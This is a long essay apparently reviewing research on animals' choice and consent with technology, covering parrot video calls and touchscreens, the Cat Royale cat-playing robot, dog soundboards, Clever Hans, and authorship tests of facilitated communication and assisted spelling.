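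The recordings roughly test how much the direct effect of ringing the bell matters to parrots. The bell worked equally well for recordings and live calls, so if the birds had rung only for the pleasure of making a picture appear, they should have rung about as often for both. They rang much less for recordings. However, a live parrot looks up, calls back and sometimes copies the caller, so live calls may be more attractive partly because the caller has more control over what happens.

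Browning and Veit admit that animals may choose what they want now even if it harms them later, as when they overeat unhealthy food, so keepers sometimes have to restrict their choices. They also admit that the humans who design the devices may build in their own idea of what an animal would like. They think critics overstate this worry, because designers can watch how animals respond to prototypes. That is a fair answer for options the prototype includes, but the parrots had no way to ask for a compatible bird in the same room, just as the horses had no way to ask for a roof.

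Browning and Veit also say that screens should not replace real company. They would use calls to supplement it or to help an animal through a period of unavoidable isolation. But many pet parrots are isolated for years, and an owner who is pleased with the calls may feel less need to look for a companion for the bird. Kleinberger and colleagues instead suggest letting parrots meet on screen first to see which of them might get along.

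If control is good for an animal, taking it away is presumably bad. The bell was available only in sessions that owners had scheduled, and after the study ended, 64% of owners said they intended to keep offering calls. The other owners' birds had learned to ask for something they might never be offered again. *No More Angry Birds* (Kleinberger, Cunha and colleagues, 2024), a later study of how parrots use touchscreens, quotes an owner who said "I think he misses it" about a bird that kept looking at the place where the study's app had been.

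### Tongues, noses and touchscreens

Capacity also depends on whether the device suits the animal's body. Parrots usually operate a touchscreen with their tongues. In the 2024 touchscreen study, 17 parrots completed a task of touching circles that appeared one after another on a tablet, and their owners then did the same task. The median parrot hit 42% of the circles with its first tap, compared with 96% for the median human. In nearly half of their touches, the parrots tapped two or more times within 0.3 seconds, which the humans never did, and one bird tapped 41 times in a single burst.

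The parrots hit 19% of the smallest circles and 47% of the largest. They were no more precise with the large circles, but more of their taps landed inside. The researchers recommend targets of at least about 26 millimetres. With photographs much smaller than that, a parrot could often call the wrong bird, and an observer might conclude that it had no favourites.

The distance between circles made no clear difference, which is surprising because it matters a great deal to humans. Designers of human interfaces rely on Fitts's law, which predicts the time a person needs to reach a target:

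time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

Here a and b are constants for the device and the task. For a button 2 centimetres wide, the logarithm is 2 at a distance of 4 centimetres and 3 at a distance of 8, so doubling the distance adds a fixed amount of time. For each parrot, the formula explained at most about a tenth of the variation in movement time. The researchers attribute this to the parrot's eyes being so close to its tongue that it has to pull back after each touch to find the next target, which takes about as long wherever the target is. Moving two buttons closer together would therefore save a parrot little time, and making them smaller to fit might reduce its accuracy.

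Several birds in the pilot missed circles because of the rewards, not their anatomy. They worked out that they would get a treat at the end of a series however badly they did, and began to ignore the circles. The team added a warm-up in which every touch earned a reward. Another pilot bird tried to quit the app when it was tired, which lost the data, so the team gave the birds an exit button. The button let them stop without relying on an owner to read their body language.

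Dogs have different difficulties. Yang-Fu, Menne and colleagues (2026), in *On the (limited) use of touchscreen-based behavioural and cognitive research with dogs*, found only 14 journal articles since 2007 in which dogs used touchscreens, although researchers published 1,133 on dog behaviour and cognition between 2019 and 2024 alone. They suggest several reasons why a dog's touch may not match its choice:

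- Many screens sense touch electrically, and a wet nose or saliva can trigger false touches.
- Dogs often slide their noses from one target to another, while most software expects separate taps.
- A dog's eyes are some way behind the tip of its nose, so the nose may land beside the picture the dog is looking at. The size of the gap depends on the breed.
- Dogs see mainly in blues and yellows, so they may struggle to tell a red button from a green one. A screen that looks steady to a person may also flicker to a dog.
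- Handlers sometimes hold a dog back between trials, and a slightly late release can influence its choice even if the handler can't see the screen.

Any of these errors could make a dog with a firm preference look indifferent, or give it a preference it doesn't have. Designers can reduce them with larger targets and stronger contrasts, or by registering a choice only when the nose leaves the screen, so the dog can correct itself. They can also require the animal to confirm its choice, but the method has to suit the species. Researchers who work with chickens have required several pecks at the same picture to screen out clumsy touches. A parrot could pass that test by accident with one burst of tongue taps. Ringing a bell and then touching a photograph is a better check for parrots because a burst of taps can't complete both steps.

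Some animals cannot or will not use even a well-fitted screen. Training a dog to use one can take more than a hundred sessions, and researchers often exclude dogs that fail to learn or lose interest. The remaining dogs may be bolder, more persistent or fonder of food than other dogs. Yang-Fu and colleagues recommend comparing the dogs that finish with those that don't. The same comparison would be useful for parrots, since three of the 18 birds in the video-call study and three of the 20 in the touchscreen study left before the main tests began.

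## A robot that plays with cats

In Cat Royale, a 2023 artwork, three cats could chase a toy if they felt like it, without first having to learn what a device did, as the parrots and dogs at touchscreens had. People and software watched the cats and worked out what to offer next. A national research programme had engaged the British artists' group Blast Theory to create a work about trust in robots, and the group made it with computing researchers, mostly from the University of Nottingham. Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025), in *Cat Royale*, ask whether we should trust robots to care for our loved ones.

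The cats, Ghostbuster, Clover and Pumpkin, were a parent and two offspring. They spent two three-hour sessions a day for twelve days in a luxurious enclosure with dens, high walkways, a scratching post and a water fountain. A robot arm in the middle offered them more than 500 games and treats. Eight cameras filmed the sessions, and the artists edited the footage into an eight-hour film that has toured museums and galleries.

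Clara Mancini, who had proposed mediated and contingent consent, was on the Cat Royale research team. The project therefore shows how far a team that took her principles seriously could follow them while also trying to please an audience.

### How the software chose the games

Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, describe a loop that ran every few minutes:

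1. About six minutes after the last game, a program called the decision engine proposed a new one for a particular cat.
2. The lead artist accepted or refused the proposal.
3. An operator started the arm, which took a toy from a rack and dragged, dangled or threw it.
4. The artists, watching through a one-way mirror, scored each cat from 0 to 5 on the Participation in Play scale, a veterinary tool. A cat that showed no interest or retreated got 0, and one that played enthusiastically and moved around got 5.
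5. The decision engine used the scores to choose later proposals.

At first the engine proposed games more or less at random. As scores accumulated, it increasingly proposed games that had gone well with the cat in question. Computer scientists call this moving from exploration to exploitation. A program that exploited from the start might settle on the first toy a cat chased and never discover one the cat liked better.

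On the ninth afternoon, the engine suggested a game for Ghostbuster with the "helicopter", a small feathered propeller on a string. Pumpkin pounced first. Ghostbuster joined in and followed the toy for several minutes before losing interest, while Clover watched from a den near the ceiling. The system recorded a 3% rise in Ghostbuster's happiness.

The artists refused 226 proposals, or roughly three in ten, and asked for a specific game 17 times. They refused some games because the robot had just played them, a ball had blocked the tube it was meant to roll through, or a cat had eaten enough treats. Schneiders and colleagues point out that each refusal left the engine with less data about that game. Its estimates of what the cats liked therefore depended partly on which games the artists had allowed.

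A more serious weakness of the scoring is that the artists who gave the scores also approved the games and wanted a film that audiences would enjoy. A lively cat raised the score and improved the film. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the artists scored fairly. The team had 576 hours of footage and could have checked by having a sample scored by someone who didn't know which games the engine favoured.

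### A play score called happiness

The animal researchers on the project objected to the word "happiness" because they doubted that such a simple, all-embracing measure was scientifically valid. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the artists liked the claim that a machine could measure happiness because it would provoke the audience, while the computer scientists wanted something easy to implement. The team settled on the Participation in Play scale, reasoning that because the system's task was to make the cats happy by playing with them, play was the right measure of that happiness. Viewers still saw on-screen captions reporting that a cat's happiness had gone up by 2%.

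The animal researchers were right to worry, because the score can mislead in both directions. A cat dozing contentedly in a den gets a 0, and a cat that plays hard gets a high score even though it may be frustrated. Frustration is a known concern with screen games that let cats hunt but never catch anything.

The cats in Cat Royale could at least catch their toys. On the tenth day, Clover discovered that she could overpower one of the robot arm's joints by pulling from a certain angle. As the game was about to end, she kept attacking an orange toy bird until she tore it from the robot. She dragged it away, and its string tipped over the water fountain. *Tangles* (2025), a later paper on physical collisions with technology, describes how the operators saw the arm bending and decided to let go of the toy. Schneiders and colleagues think that catching her prey was good for Clover. Her struggle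 is also better evidence of what she wanted than the artists' scores, because she put effort into getting the toy, much as Dawkins's hens had to give something up for what they wanted.

A happiness score presented with too much confidence may make people think in a gallery, but it could do harm in a product. An owner who sees on a phone that the cat is happy has less reason to check on it. Schneiders and colleagues cite research by Shaun Lawson and colleagues, who showed cat owners designs for imaginary pet-monitoring devices. The owners were willing to trust the information, though it had little scientific validity.

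### Who could stop the robot

The team chose a weak robot arm. It could lift only half a kilogram and reach 76 centimetres, so it was unlikely to hurt a cat and easy to get away from. It moved only while the operator held down a button, and a separate emergency stop cut its power. On the third day, a feather boa snagged on a pipe that might have broken and hit the cats. The operator released the button and freed the boa by steering each joint by hand. The team later shortened the stick that held the boa.

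A Cat Welfare Officer with postgraduate training in animal behaviour watched for subtler problems. Every 15 minutes, a tablet prompted the officer to give each cat a Cat Stress Score from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified), based on signs such as its ears, pupils, whiskers, tail and voice. The officer could have the cats removed. Their owner also moved into the studio for 17 days, including five days for the cats to get used to it.

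The software aimed for a high play score, while the officer took the stress observations to a daily meeting of artists, vets and researchers, who decided whether to change anything. This division was sensible because software that tried to balance the play and stress scores might have accepted some stress in exchange for a lot of play, and because the officer, unlike the artists, did not have to produce a film.

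Nobody had to withdraw a cat or use the emergency stop to protect one. The officer and the owner both thought the cats enjoyed the games, though Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that this was an informal impression. Even if it is correct, it would be little evidence of the robot's value. In the helicopter game, the cats followed the toy and seemed uninterested in the arm, so their owner might have entertained them just as well with a feather on a stick. A fair test would have compared the robot with an owner using a toy like that.

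### What three ethics boards asked for

Before any of this could happen, the project went through eighteen months of review by three boards at the university.

The Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which has a legal duty to oversee all the university's research on animals, rejected the first application. It found "no clear experimental design" and asked what data the team would collect. One adviser had remarked that the application gave cat welfare as its main goal but seemed to be about the public's mixed feelings towards automation. The team replied that it was making an artwork and developing a technology with animals, not testing hypotheses about cats. The review body let the project proceed and asked for updates, but it still worried about the line between art and science and about the university's reputation.

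The Computer Science Research Ethics Committee was responsible for the people involved. It asked the team to give details of interviews and surveys, protect people's identities on social media, and clarify whether welfare experts would be on site. It also asked the team to consider whether calling the enclosure a "cat utopia" might provoke hostility, for example from people who felt that AI was being forced on animals without their consent. The committee approved the human side of the project but remained uneasy about the cats, so the science faculty sent the team to a third board.

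That board, the veterinary school's Committee for Animals and Research Ethics, saw the design in the last month of development. It asked for a long enough habituation period and for details of the officer's experience and the rating scales. It also asked whether the cats already lived together and whether anyone would monitor them outside the enclosure. It required the team to describe Cat Royale publicly as a "one-off exercise" that could not support conclusions about other cats.

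The applications gave the boards only practical reasons for choosing cats. They left out the artists' expectation that the animals' combination of cuteness and independence would make audiences uncomfortable. Benford and colleagues say the team thought this artistic reason was outside the boards' scope, or perhaps feared that it would confuse matters. They now suspect that it influenced the boards' reactions anyway. The omission matters because a board that speaks for animals relies heavily on what applicants tell it.

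### Who benefits and what counts as knowledge

Benford and colleagues explain the friction with a map that they call beneficiary-epistemology space, epistemology being the theory of knowledge. One dimension is whether research benefits humans or animals. The other is what researchers accept as knowledge. At one end is objective knowledge from observation and repeatable experiments. At the other is interpretation, which researchers accept is shaped by their own part in the work. In simplified form, the map looks like this:

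| | Mainly benefits humans | Mainly benefits animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge from interpretation and design | Design-led computing research (familiar to the computer science committee) | Design-led animal-computer interaction |
| Knowledge from experiments | Medical research (the model behind the animal welfare body's rules) | Veterinary research (familiar to the veterinary committee) |

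Cat Royale spanned the top row, because the team hoped to give the audience something to think about and the cats a good time. Both animal boards normally worked in the bottom row, where only a sound experiment justifies involving animals, since a badly designed one puts them at risk and teaches nobody anything. The team could answer questions about harm by adding safeguards, but found benefit much harder to demonstrate. Benford and colleagues concede that it was unclear what objective grounds they had for claiming to have benefited the cats.

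The map explains well why the animal boards kept asking about methods. It is less helpful with the hardest disagreement in the project because it has no dimension for who decides. Two people can agree that the cats should benefit, and even on how to find out whether they do, yet disagree about whether a cat should be able to leave the room.

### The shut door

The cats could avoid the robot at any time by climbing to a walkway or staying in a den, but they could not leave the enclosure. Everyone agreed that a frightened or stressed cat should be taken out of the enclosure promptly. It was less clear what to do about a cat that was merely bored and more interested in what was outside.

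The team and the veterinary committee discussed adding a cat flap. The space just outside the enclosure was dark, narrow and full of cables and computers, and someone might leave its outside door open for ventilation. The team also wanted to keep the artwork running. After much discussion, it kept the enclosure closed during each three-hour session. The officer or the owner could have the cats removed if they thought this important for the cats' welfare, so a bored cat depended on one of them to notice its boredom and decide that it mattered.

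Benford and colleagues say they never fully resolved the tension. They defend the decision by arguing that protecting the cats from danger took priority over their autonomy, but they admit that a cat's departure would also have ended the show for the audience.

Safety was a good reason not to install a flap that opened onto the cables, but it didn't rule out every kind of exit. The team was building the enclosure from scratch and could have added a second cat-proof room without a robot, at some expense. The remaining reason to keep the door shut would then have been that an empty enclosure makes a dull film. That is a human interest, and the welfare principle Mancini helped write puts the interests of the individual animal first.

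An exit would also have produced better evidence. Schneiders and colleagues report that the cats waited at the door of the enclosure, apparently hoping to get in. This is encouraging, but the cats may have wanted the treats or the high perches rather than the game. If they could have left at any time, it would have been informative to see when they stayed and which games they walked out of. The parrots in the touchscreen study had an exit button for much the same purpose.

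### Scoring consent from one to five

In *Relevance, Impartiality, Welfare and Consent*, Mancini and Nannoni offer a template for judging such cases. Reviewers give a study between one and five points on each of the four principles. For consent, the scale runs as follows:

| Score | What the animals can do |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Choose whether and how to engage |
| 4 | Mostly choose whether and how to engage |
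| 3 | Choose to a limited extent |
| 2 | Mostly not dissent or withdraw |
| 1 | Not dissent or withdraw in any way |

Mancini and Nannoni's assessment of the study with Zena, the dog who tested door and light controls, shows how the principles can compensate for one another. The study was weakest on relevance. Zena was not an assistance dog, so she would benefit only if such controls one day reached ordinary homes, and they say that working with assistance dogs would have been better. But they also note the negligible risk to her, the researchers' attention to her needs, and her freedom to choose throughout whether and how to take part, which matches the description of a 5 for consent. They judge the study fairly animal-centred overall.

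These marks are only an illustration, since Benford and colleagues did not score Cat Royale in this way. The games deserve a 5, because a cat could watch, join in, leave or ignore them. Staying in the enclosure deserves about a 2, because a cat could get out only if a person agreed. Being filmed gets a 1, though there is no sign that the cameras bothered the cats. These marks average just under 3, or "limited" choice, which does not describe any of the three.

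The consent score therefore depends on what a reviewer counts as the procedure. An applicant who describes the games will get a high mark for a procedure that a critic will mark low because of the confinement. Mancini and Nannoni acknowledge that people could interpret their template very differently, and suggest writing criteria for each species. Those would be useful, but reviewers would also need to list everything that happens to the animal and score each item separately, which would have made the 2 stand out as the thing to fix.

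### Devices that go wherever the animal goes

Unlike a cat, which can escape a 76-centimetre robot arm in a couple of bounds, an animal wearing a device cannot move away from it. The researchers who tested health monitors on cows used foot sensors as well as halters. Mancini and Nannoni could not tell from the published account whether any cow wore several devices at once or kept them on after data collection ended. They infer from these omissions that the researchers did not think the cows' experience was worth discussing.

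As Mancini's example of the tagged seals suggested, researchers also have a practical reason to consider animals' welfare. *Toward an integrated ethical review process* (Nannoni and Mancini, 2024) cites work by Patrizia Paci and colleagues to support the point that tracking devices designed to be easy to wear affect animals' welfare less and yield more reliable data.

However, an animal can be comfortable in a collar it did not choose to wear. If it dislikes the collar, it can scratch at it or shake its head, but someone has to notice, interpret this correctly and take the collar off. The animal is in the same position as the bored cat behind the door, except that it cannot avoid any part of the procedure by itself. A tagged animal in the wild may have nobody close enough to notice. The case for mediated consent, including a limit on how long the device stays on, is strongest where the animal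 is least able to refuse.

### Whether it is consent at all

Critics can object that even the games in Cat Royale did not involve consent. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz points out that pets are captives, however much their owners love them. In *Considering the “Dog” in Dog–Human Interaction* (2021), she observes that therapy dogs, like most pet dogs, have little choice but to go along with their owner or handler. The cats in Cat Royale did not choose to come to the studio. Once there, they could choose to play with the robot or do something else in the same room, but only within an arrangement that people had made.

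Rewards can narrow the choice further, as Zena's treats might have done. The robot sometimes offered treats too, but the team always left out ordinary food and water, so no cat depended on the robot for a meal. Still, no precaution could have made the cats understand what the robot was for, or that hundreds of thousands of people would watch them.

These objections show that contingent consent is not informed consent. The cats' agreement is better described as assent. Horowitz still wants dogs to be able to opt in and out of studies, and notes that trainers already teach dogs a behaviour that signals agreement to a medical procedure. Handlers would also have to learn to tell willing dogs from merely tolerant ones. Horowitz cites research in which people read dogs' signals badly but improved quickly with training.

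Another criticism is that freedom from suffering and the chance to refuse are not enough. Van der Linden (2022), in *Animal-centered design needs dignity*, argues that dignity should be the field's central principle, and uses the definition in the Swiss Animal Welfare Act of 2005. The Act defines dignity as an animal's inherent worth, which someone disregards by imposing a strain on the animal that no overriding interest justifies. Strain includes humiliation, major interference with the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use as an instrument. Legal scholars say humiliation includes making fun of an animal, treating it as an object and depriving it of all control.

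Van der Linden is most concerned about control. An automatic feeder may only transfer control of a cat's food from its owner to a machine, even though it seems to make the cat less dependent on its owner. Some pets went hungry when their smart feeders failed. He asks designers to consider whether they are using technology to avoid rethinking a relationship between people and animals. The question applies to Cat Royale because a robot that plays with a cat may relieve its owner of doing so. Benford and colleagues themselves wondered whether the project might look like a kind of circus.

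Dignity covers something that consent and welfare miss. A cat can't object to a film it doesn't know about, and the film does it no obvious harm, yet it might still be wrong to make the cat look ridiculous. But the principle makes the problem of spokespersons worse. A cat's behaviour can show designers that they are wrong about whether it wants to play, but it can't show whether a film humiliates the cat, so people have to settle that among themselves. Van der Linden concedes that we can only think about humiliation from a human point of view. The Swiss definition also lets other interests override the strain, so it still requires the weighing of harms and benefits that he hopes to get beyond.

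A defender of contingent consent can grant most of this and still insist that an animal's refusal counts. Because captivity, treats and training all push an animal towards taking part, its refusal is strong evidence that it is unwilling, while its participation is only weak evidence that it is willing. Nannoni and Mancini also argue that subjecting an animal to a procedure without its consent is an ethical harm even if its welfare doesn't suffer, and that ethics boards should include this harm when they weigh harms against benefits. On this view, a cat's scratching at the door is a reason to open it, even if the cat's stress score hasn't risen.

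A rule that dissent must always win would be too strict. A cat may fight a vaccination that could save its life, and farmers and vets routinely take blood from animals that plainly object. A more workable rule would let an animal's refusal stop whatever people do mainly for their own purposes. A spokesperson could override the refusal for the animal's own good, but would have to explain why nothing gentler would work. In Cat Royale, that rule would have allowed the team to keep a bored cat away from the cables, but not to keep it in front of the cameras if a safe room had been available next door.

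## Talking buttons for dogs and assisted spelling for people

Unlike a cat's scratching at a door, an answer that an animal or a person seems to give in human words may come from a helper standing close by. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who by 1904 was famous for reading, spelling and arithmetic. He answered mostly by tapping a hoof, and got a bit of bread or carrot for a right answer.

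### How Hans knew when to stop

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse in a tent in the courtyard of its owner, Mr von Osten. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

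| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Find a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could. So Hans was relying on a visual cue, which Pfungst found by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

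Von Osten did not know he was making the movement. Pfungst found that a questioner could make Hans fail by suppressing it, or get any answer by making it on purpose. People who watched Pfungst work with the horse never noticed the movement unless they already knew about it.

Mancini's conditions for mediated consent include knowing the individual animal well. Von Osten knew Hans better than anyone, but still misread him. He believed the horse could hear questions he said silently to himself, and he had run dozens of tests that seemed to prove it.

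Pfungst's account also shows how easily information can leak into a blind test. Von Osten at first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as blind, which would have led to the conclusion that the horse didn't need to see. In another series, Hans named the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper happened to be present and admitted knowing the days for those four.

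### Teaching dogs to press buttons

Thousands of dog owners now give their pets soundboards, sets of buttons that each play a word in the owner's recorded voice. Most owners train their dogs by what they call modelling, in which the owner repeatedly presses a button such as "outside" and then opens the door. When the dog presses a button, even by accidentally stepping on it, the owner acts on the word.

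A dog could learn a lot this way, but it could also learn to watch its owner. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that dogs often follow human cues that contradict what they can perceive. Handlers of sniffer dogs may linger where they expect to find something, which gives the dog a strong hint.

Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, took precautions against this. Two researchers visited 30 dogs at home. One researcher put coloured stickers over the labels of the buttons for going outside, playing and eating, and over a new button for a nonsense word, "daxing". The owner sat in the room wearing a sleep mask and noise-cancelling headphones. The second researcher, who was listening to music, knew only which colour to press, so the dog was the only one in the room who heard the word.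 After pressing the button, the researcher stood still for a minute. Coders later watched the videos with the people blacked out, and noted whether the dog turned to the door, its toys or its bowl.

In a second experiment, owners tested another 29 dogs. Over four days, each owner pressed every button once and spoke every word once. The owners wore mirrored sunglasses and were told not to react for a minute, but they knew which word they had given.

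Across the two experiments, the odds that a dog's behaviour was directed at toys were about seven times higher after "play" than on average across the three real words, as were the odds for the door after "outside". The change is smaller when expressed as a share of behaviour. The fitted model implies that, for a typical dog, toy-directed behaviour rose from about 15% of what the coders recorded to about 55%. The sevenfold estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 times to 56 times.

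Food words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest the dogs had already eaten or did not expect a meal in the middle of the working day.

Dogs responded about as well to spoken words as to words played by buttons, so they were not relying only on a button's position on the board. Their responses were also similar whether a stranger or the owner pressed the button, but this comparison is weaker because the strangers and the owners tested different dogs.

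The researcher-led experiment is a fair equivalent of Pfungst's test, and the dogs passed it for two words out of three. But it tested how the dogs responded to words, while owners buy the buttons hoping that the dog will talk. Many dogs without soundboards also respond to words, such as by running to the door when somebody mentions a walk.

### What 195,000 presses can show

*Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) analyses button presses that owners logged in a phone app. Over 21 months, the owners of 152 dogs logged 194,901 pressing events, 29% of which involved more than one button. The analysis was designed to rule out imitation of owners, random pressing and accidental steps on the buttons.

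Copying was the easiest to deal with. Owners had logged 65,682 presses of their own, and these barely predicted which buttons their dogs pressed.

To test for randomness, the researchers drew a network for each dog, linking any two buttons the dog had pressed one after the other. If a dog often combines "want" with "food", "outside" or "play", but rarely combines those three with each other, "want" is a hub, and an index of the network's structure is near −1. The researchers also generated 1,000 random networks for each soundboard, with the same number of buttons and links, and the index for those centred on 0. The most common value among the dogs was −0.84, although some dogs' networks looked no different from random ones.

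A dog that always crosses its board by the same route would also produce a pattern, so the researchers looked for pairs of words that recurred across dogs. Because owners arrange their boards differently, accidental presses should not favour the same words in every home. Yet dogs combined "food" and "play" more often than the popularity of each button would predict. They combined "want" and "now" less often than predicted, which would be unexpected if they were forming English phrases.

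These results make it hard to believe that the dogs were pressing buttons aimlessly, but they don't show that a dog that presses "outside" means outside. A dog might have learned only that one button makes its owner leap up and another usually produces a biscuit. Its presses would still be deliberate and far from random, whatever words the owner had recorded. Bastos and colleagues say that reference, meaning whether the dog uses the word to stand for the thing, is beyond the scope of their paper.

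The owners may also have created some of the pattern. They were more likely to respond to a pair that sounded like a sentence, and perhaps more likely to log it. The researchers think it improbable that owners in so many households would all favour the same pairs. That seems too confident, because the owners share a culture and have similar daily routines with their dogs, and most would find "food" and "play" a sensible thing for a dog to say. The team is now continuously recording some of the dogs, which should prevent selective logging but not selective responding.

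Earlier research on apes had the same problem. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird", some observers thought she had coined a name for it. Sceptics could reply that she had named the water and the bird separately.

A better test would give the dog information its owner lacks. A stranger could show the dog either an empty water bowl or its lead in another room, then return it to an owner who didn't know which it had seen. If a second person, hearing only the buttons, could regularly identify the object, the message would have come from the dog. The Norwegian horses came closer to this than the dogs have, because the weather gave researchers an independent reason to expect one symbol or the other.

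Both studies have authors affiliated with the company that makes the buttons, which has an interest in the results. The comprehension study lists FluentPet, which sells soundboards, and the analysis of presses lists CleverPet, the company behind the FluentPet brand. Blind coding and preregistered analyses protect the comprehension study fairly well from bias. The analysis of presses depends much more on owners who had chosen to buy a soundboard and kept using it long enough to log at least 200 interactions.

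### A cup on one card and a bus stop on the other

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters. The method became popular in the early 1990s. Baker, in *Facilitated Communication*, recalls children with no known reading skills who suddenly began to write poetry. Many of the children were autistic, and others had intellectual disabilities. Parents who had waited years for their child to say a word were reading whole paragraphs.

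A tester can find out who is writing by giving the speller information that the facilitator doesn't have. This message-passing test works in the same way as Pfungst's whispered sums. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, ran one with all 11 pupils who regularly used the method in two Finnish schools. School staff considered six of the pupils intellectually normal or even superior, based on what they had typed with help.

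In one task, the tester showed the pupil a picture of a car, a train, a cup or a glass and asked for its name. The facilitator could not see that picture, but had a sheet with four others, including a woman eating a sandwich and a man at a bus stop. The pupil then pointed to letters with support from the facilitator's hand. The answers included "bus, person stands at the bus stop" and "eat cake she is a woman". All 34 answers were wrong. Ten were nonsense, and 13 of the rest included things that only the facilitator had seen.

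In another task, the pupil saw a rabbit asleep in a cage while the facilitator had only the word "sleeps". Nobody mentioned a rabbit in the answers, which included "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night".

In the main tasks, pupils gave the right answer in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew it, and in 3 of 190 when the facilitator didn't. One of those three is doubtful, because the pupil who correctly spelled "pocketknife" had just typed the same word for a ball, and it had come up in earlier tests. The researchers also asked pupils to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed, and none succeeded. When the tester quietly turned the keyboard face down, two pupils turned it back over, while with the others, typing continued on the blank side.

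These results match those of the first controlled studies. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested the 12 most competent users at an institution for autistic people, with nine facilitators. When speller and facilitator saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were the ones the facilitators had seen. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people and found no unexpected literacy even after 20 hours of training.

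According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, the facilitators in the Wheeler study believed firmly in it, had told the spellers that the purpose was to prove it real, and were devastated by the outcome. Researchers attribute the typing to small movements that facilitators make unknowingly, as people do at a séance. In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) offer a favourable case report based on motion sensors, but acknowledge that most controlled studies failed to confirm that the autistic participants wrote the messages.

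### Letterboards without touch

The newer methods don't use a supporting hand. In the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds a letterboard and encourages the speller with words or gestures while the speller points to letters. Elizabeth Vosseller founded Spelling to Communicate after training under Soma Mukhopadhyay, the founder of the Rapid Prompting Method. Vosseller's method alone has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries, according to the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?*. It also has political support in 2026. KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism* reports that three members of a US federal autism panel described their own adult children learning to communicate through spelling.

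Nobody moves the speller's arm, so the failures of the 1990s don't automatically apply to this method. But a helper who holds the board can tilt or shift it and decide when an answer is finished, and Hans produced correct answers with less help than that.

*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Howard and colleagues, July 2026) found no studies that could establish who writes the messages. The search covered 5,856 records, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. The closest thing to a test was a 2018 study of one mother and her son, which found no evidence of authentic communication. It was never published in a journal because the mother withdrew her consent over a loss of anonymity.

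An empty review can't show that the newer methods fail, but Schlosser and colleagues recommend that people stop using them, or not start, until independent studies have shown that they work, because the methods resemble facilitated communication. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, a post on the same critical website, adds that the harm of attributing words to the wrong person is too serious for neutrality. That is a reasonable argument about where the burden of proof should fall, but it isn't evidence that the methods don't work.

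Supporters of assisted spelling regard the review as rigged. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), a newsletter article, points out that the reviewers predicted in their protocol that they would find few or no studies, and that they excluded research on eye movements and writing style. It also notes that some of the reviewers develop rival communication devices or testify as experts in court. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal, the best-known academic defender of assisted spelling, has a child who uses Spelling to Communicate. Since people on both sides have a stake in the outcome, there is another reason to want a test whose result doesn't depend on who runs it.

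### Following the speller's eyes

The supporters' most serious evidence comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). The researchers fitted eye-tracking glasses to nine experienced letterboard users, most of them young adults. An assistant who knew them all read a text aloud, asked 24 questions about it and held the board. The questions ranged from spelling a given word to naming something the speller once had to wait for.

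The spellers pointed to about one letter per second, and 94% of their letters were correct. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically half a second ahead. They paused longer before a new word than within one, and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

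Jaswal and colleagues argue that no hidden signal could work so well. Hans needed only a signal to stop, but to pick out one letter from 26, a helper would have to send the equivalent of about 4.7 yes-or-no signals (log₂ 26), and the speller would have to read them correctly every second for 20 letters or more. This is a good argument against a crude version of cueing, in which the speller contributes only the pointing.

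This argument is weaker if the spelling comes from both the speller's own knowledge and the assistant's cues. A speller who knows some English and has already pointed to S, U, N and F needs very little help to find the L. The rhythm of the pointing doesn't show who chose the letters either, because the assistant also knew English and might have paused between words and hurried through familiar pairs of letters. The spellers seldom looked at the assistant, but they looked at the board over 90% of the time, and the assistant was holding it and could have moved it to cue them.

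Jaswal's team and the researchers who studied the soundboards each ran 1,000 simulations and showed that the behaviour was not random. But neither team varied what the helper knew, so the simulations can't distinguish a speller's own answer from one the helper had in mind. The assistant in the eye-tracking study had read out the text and knew the answers to the factual questions. Having someone else read the text while the assistant waited outside would have been a small change.

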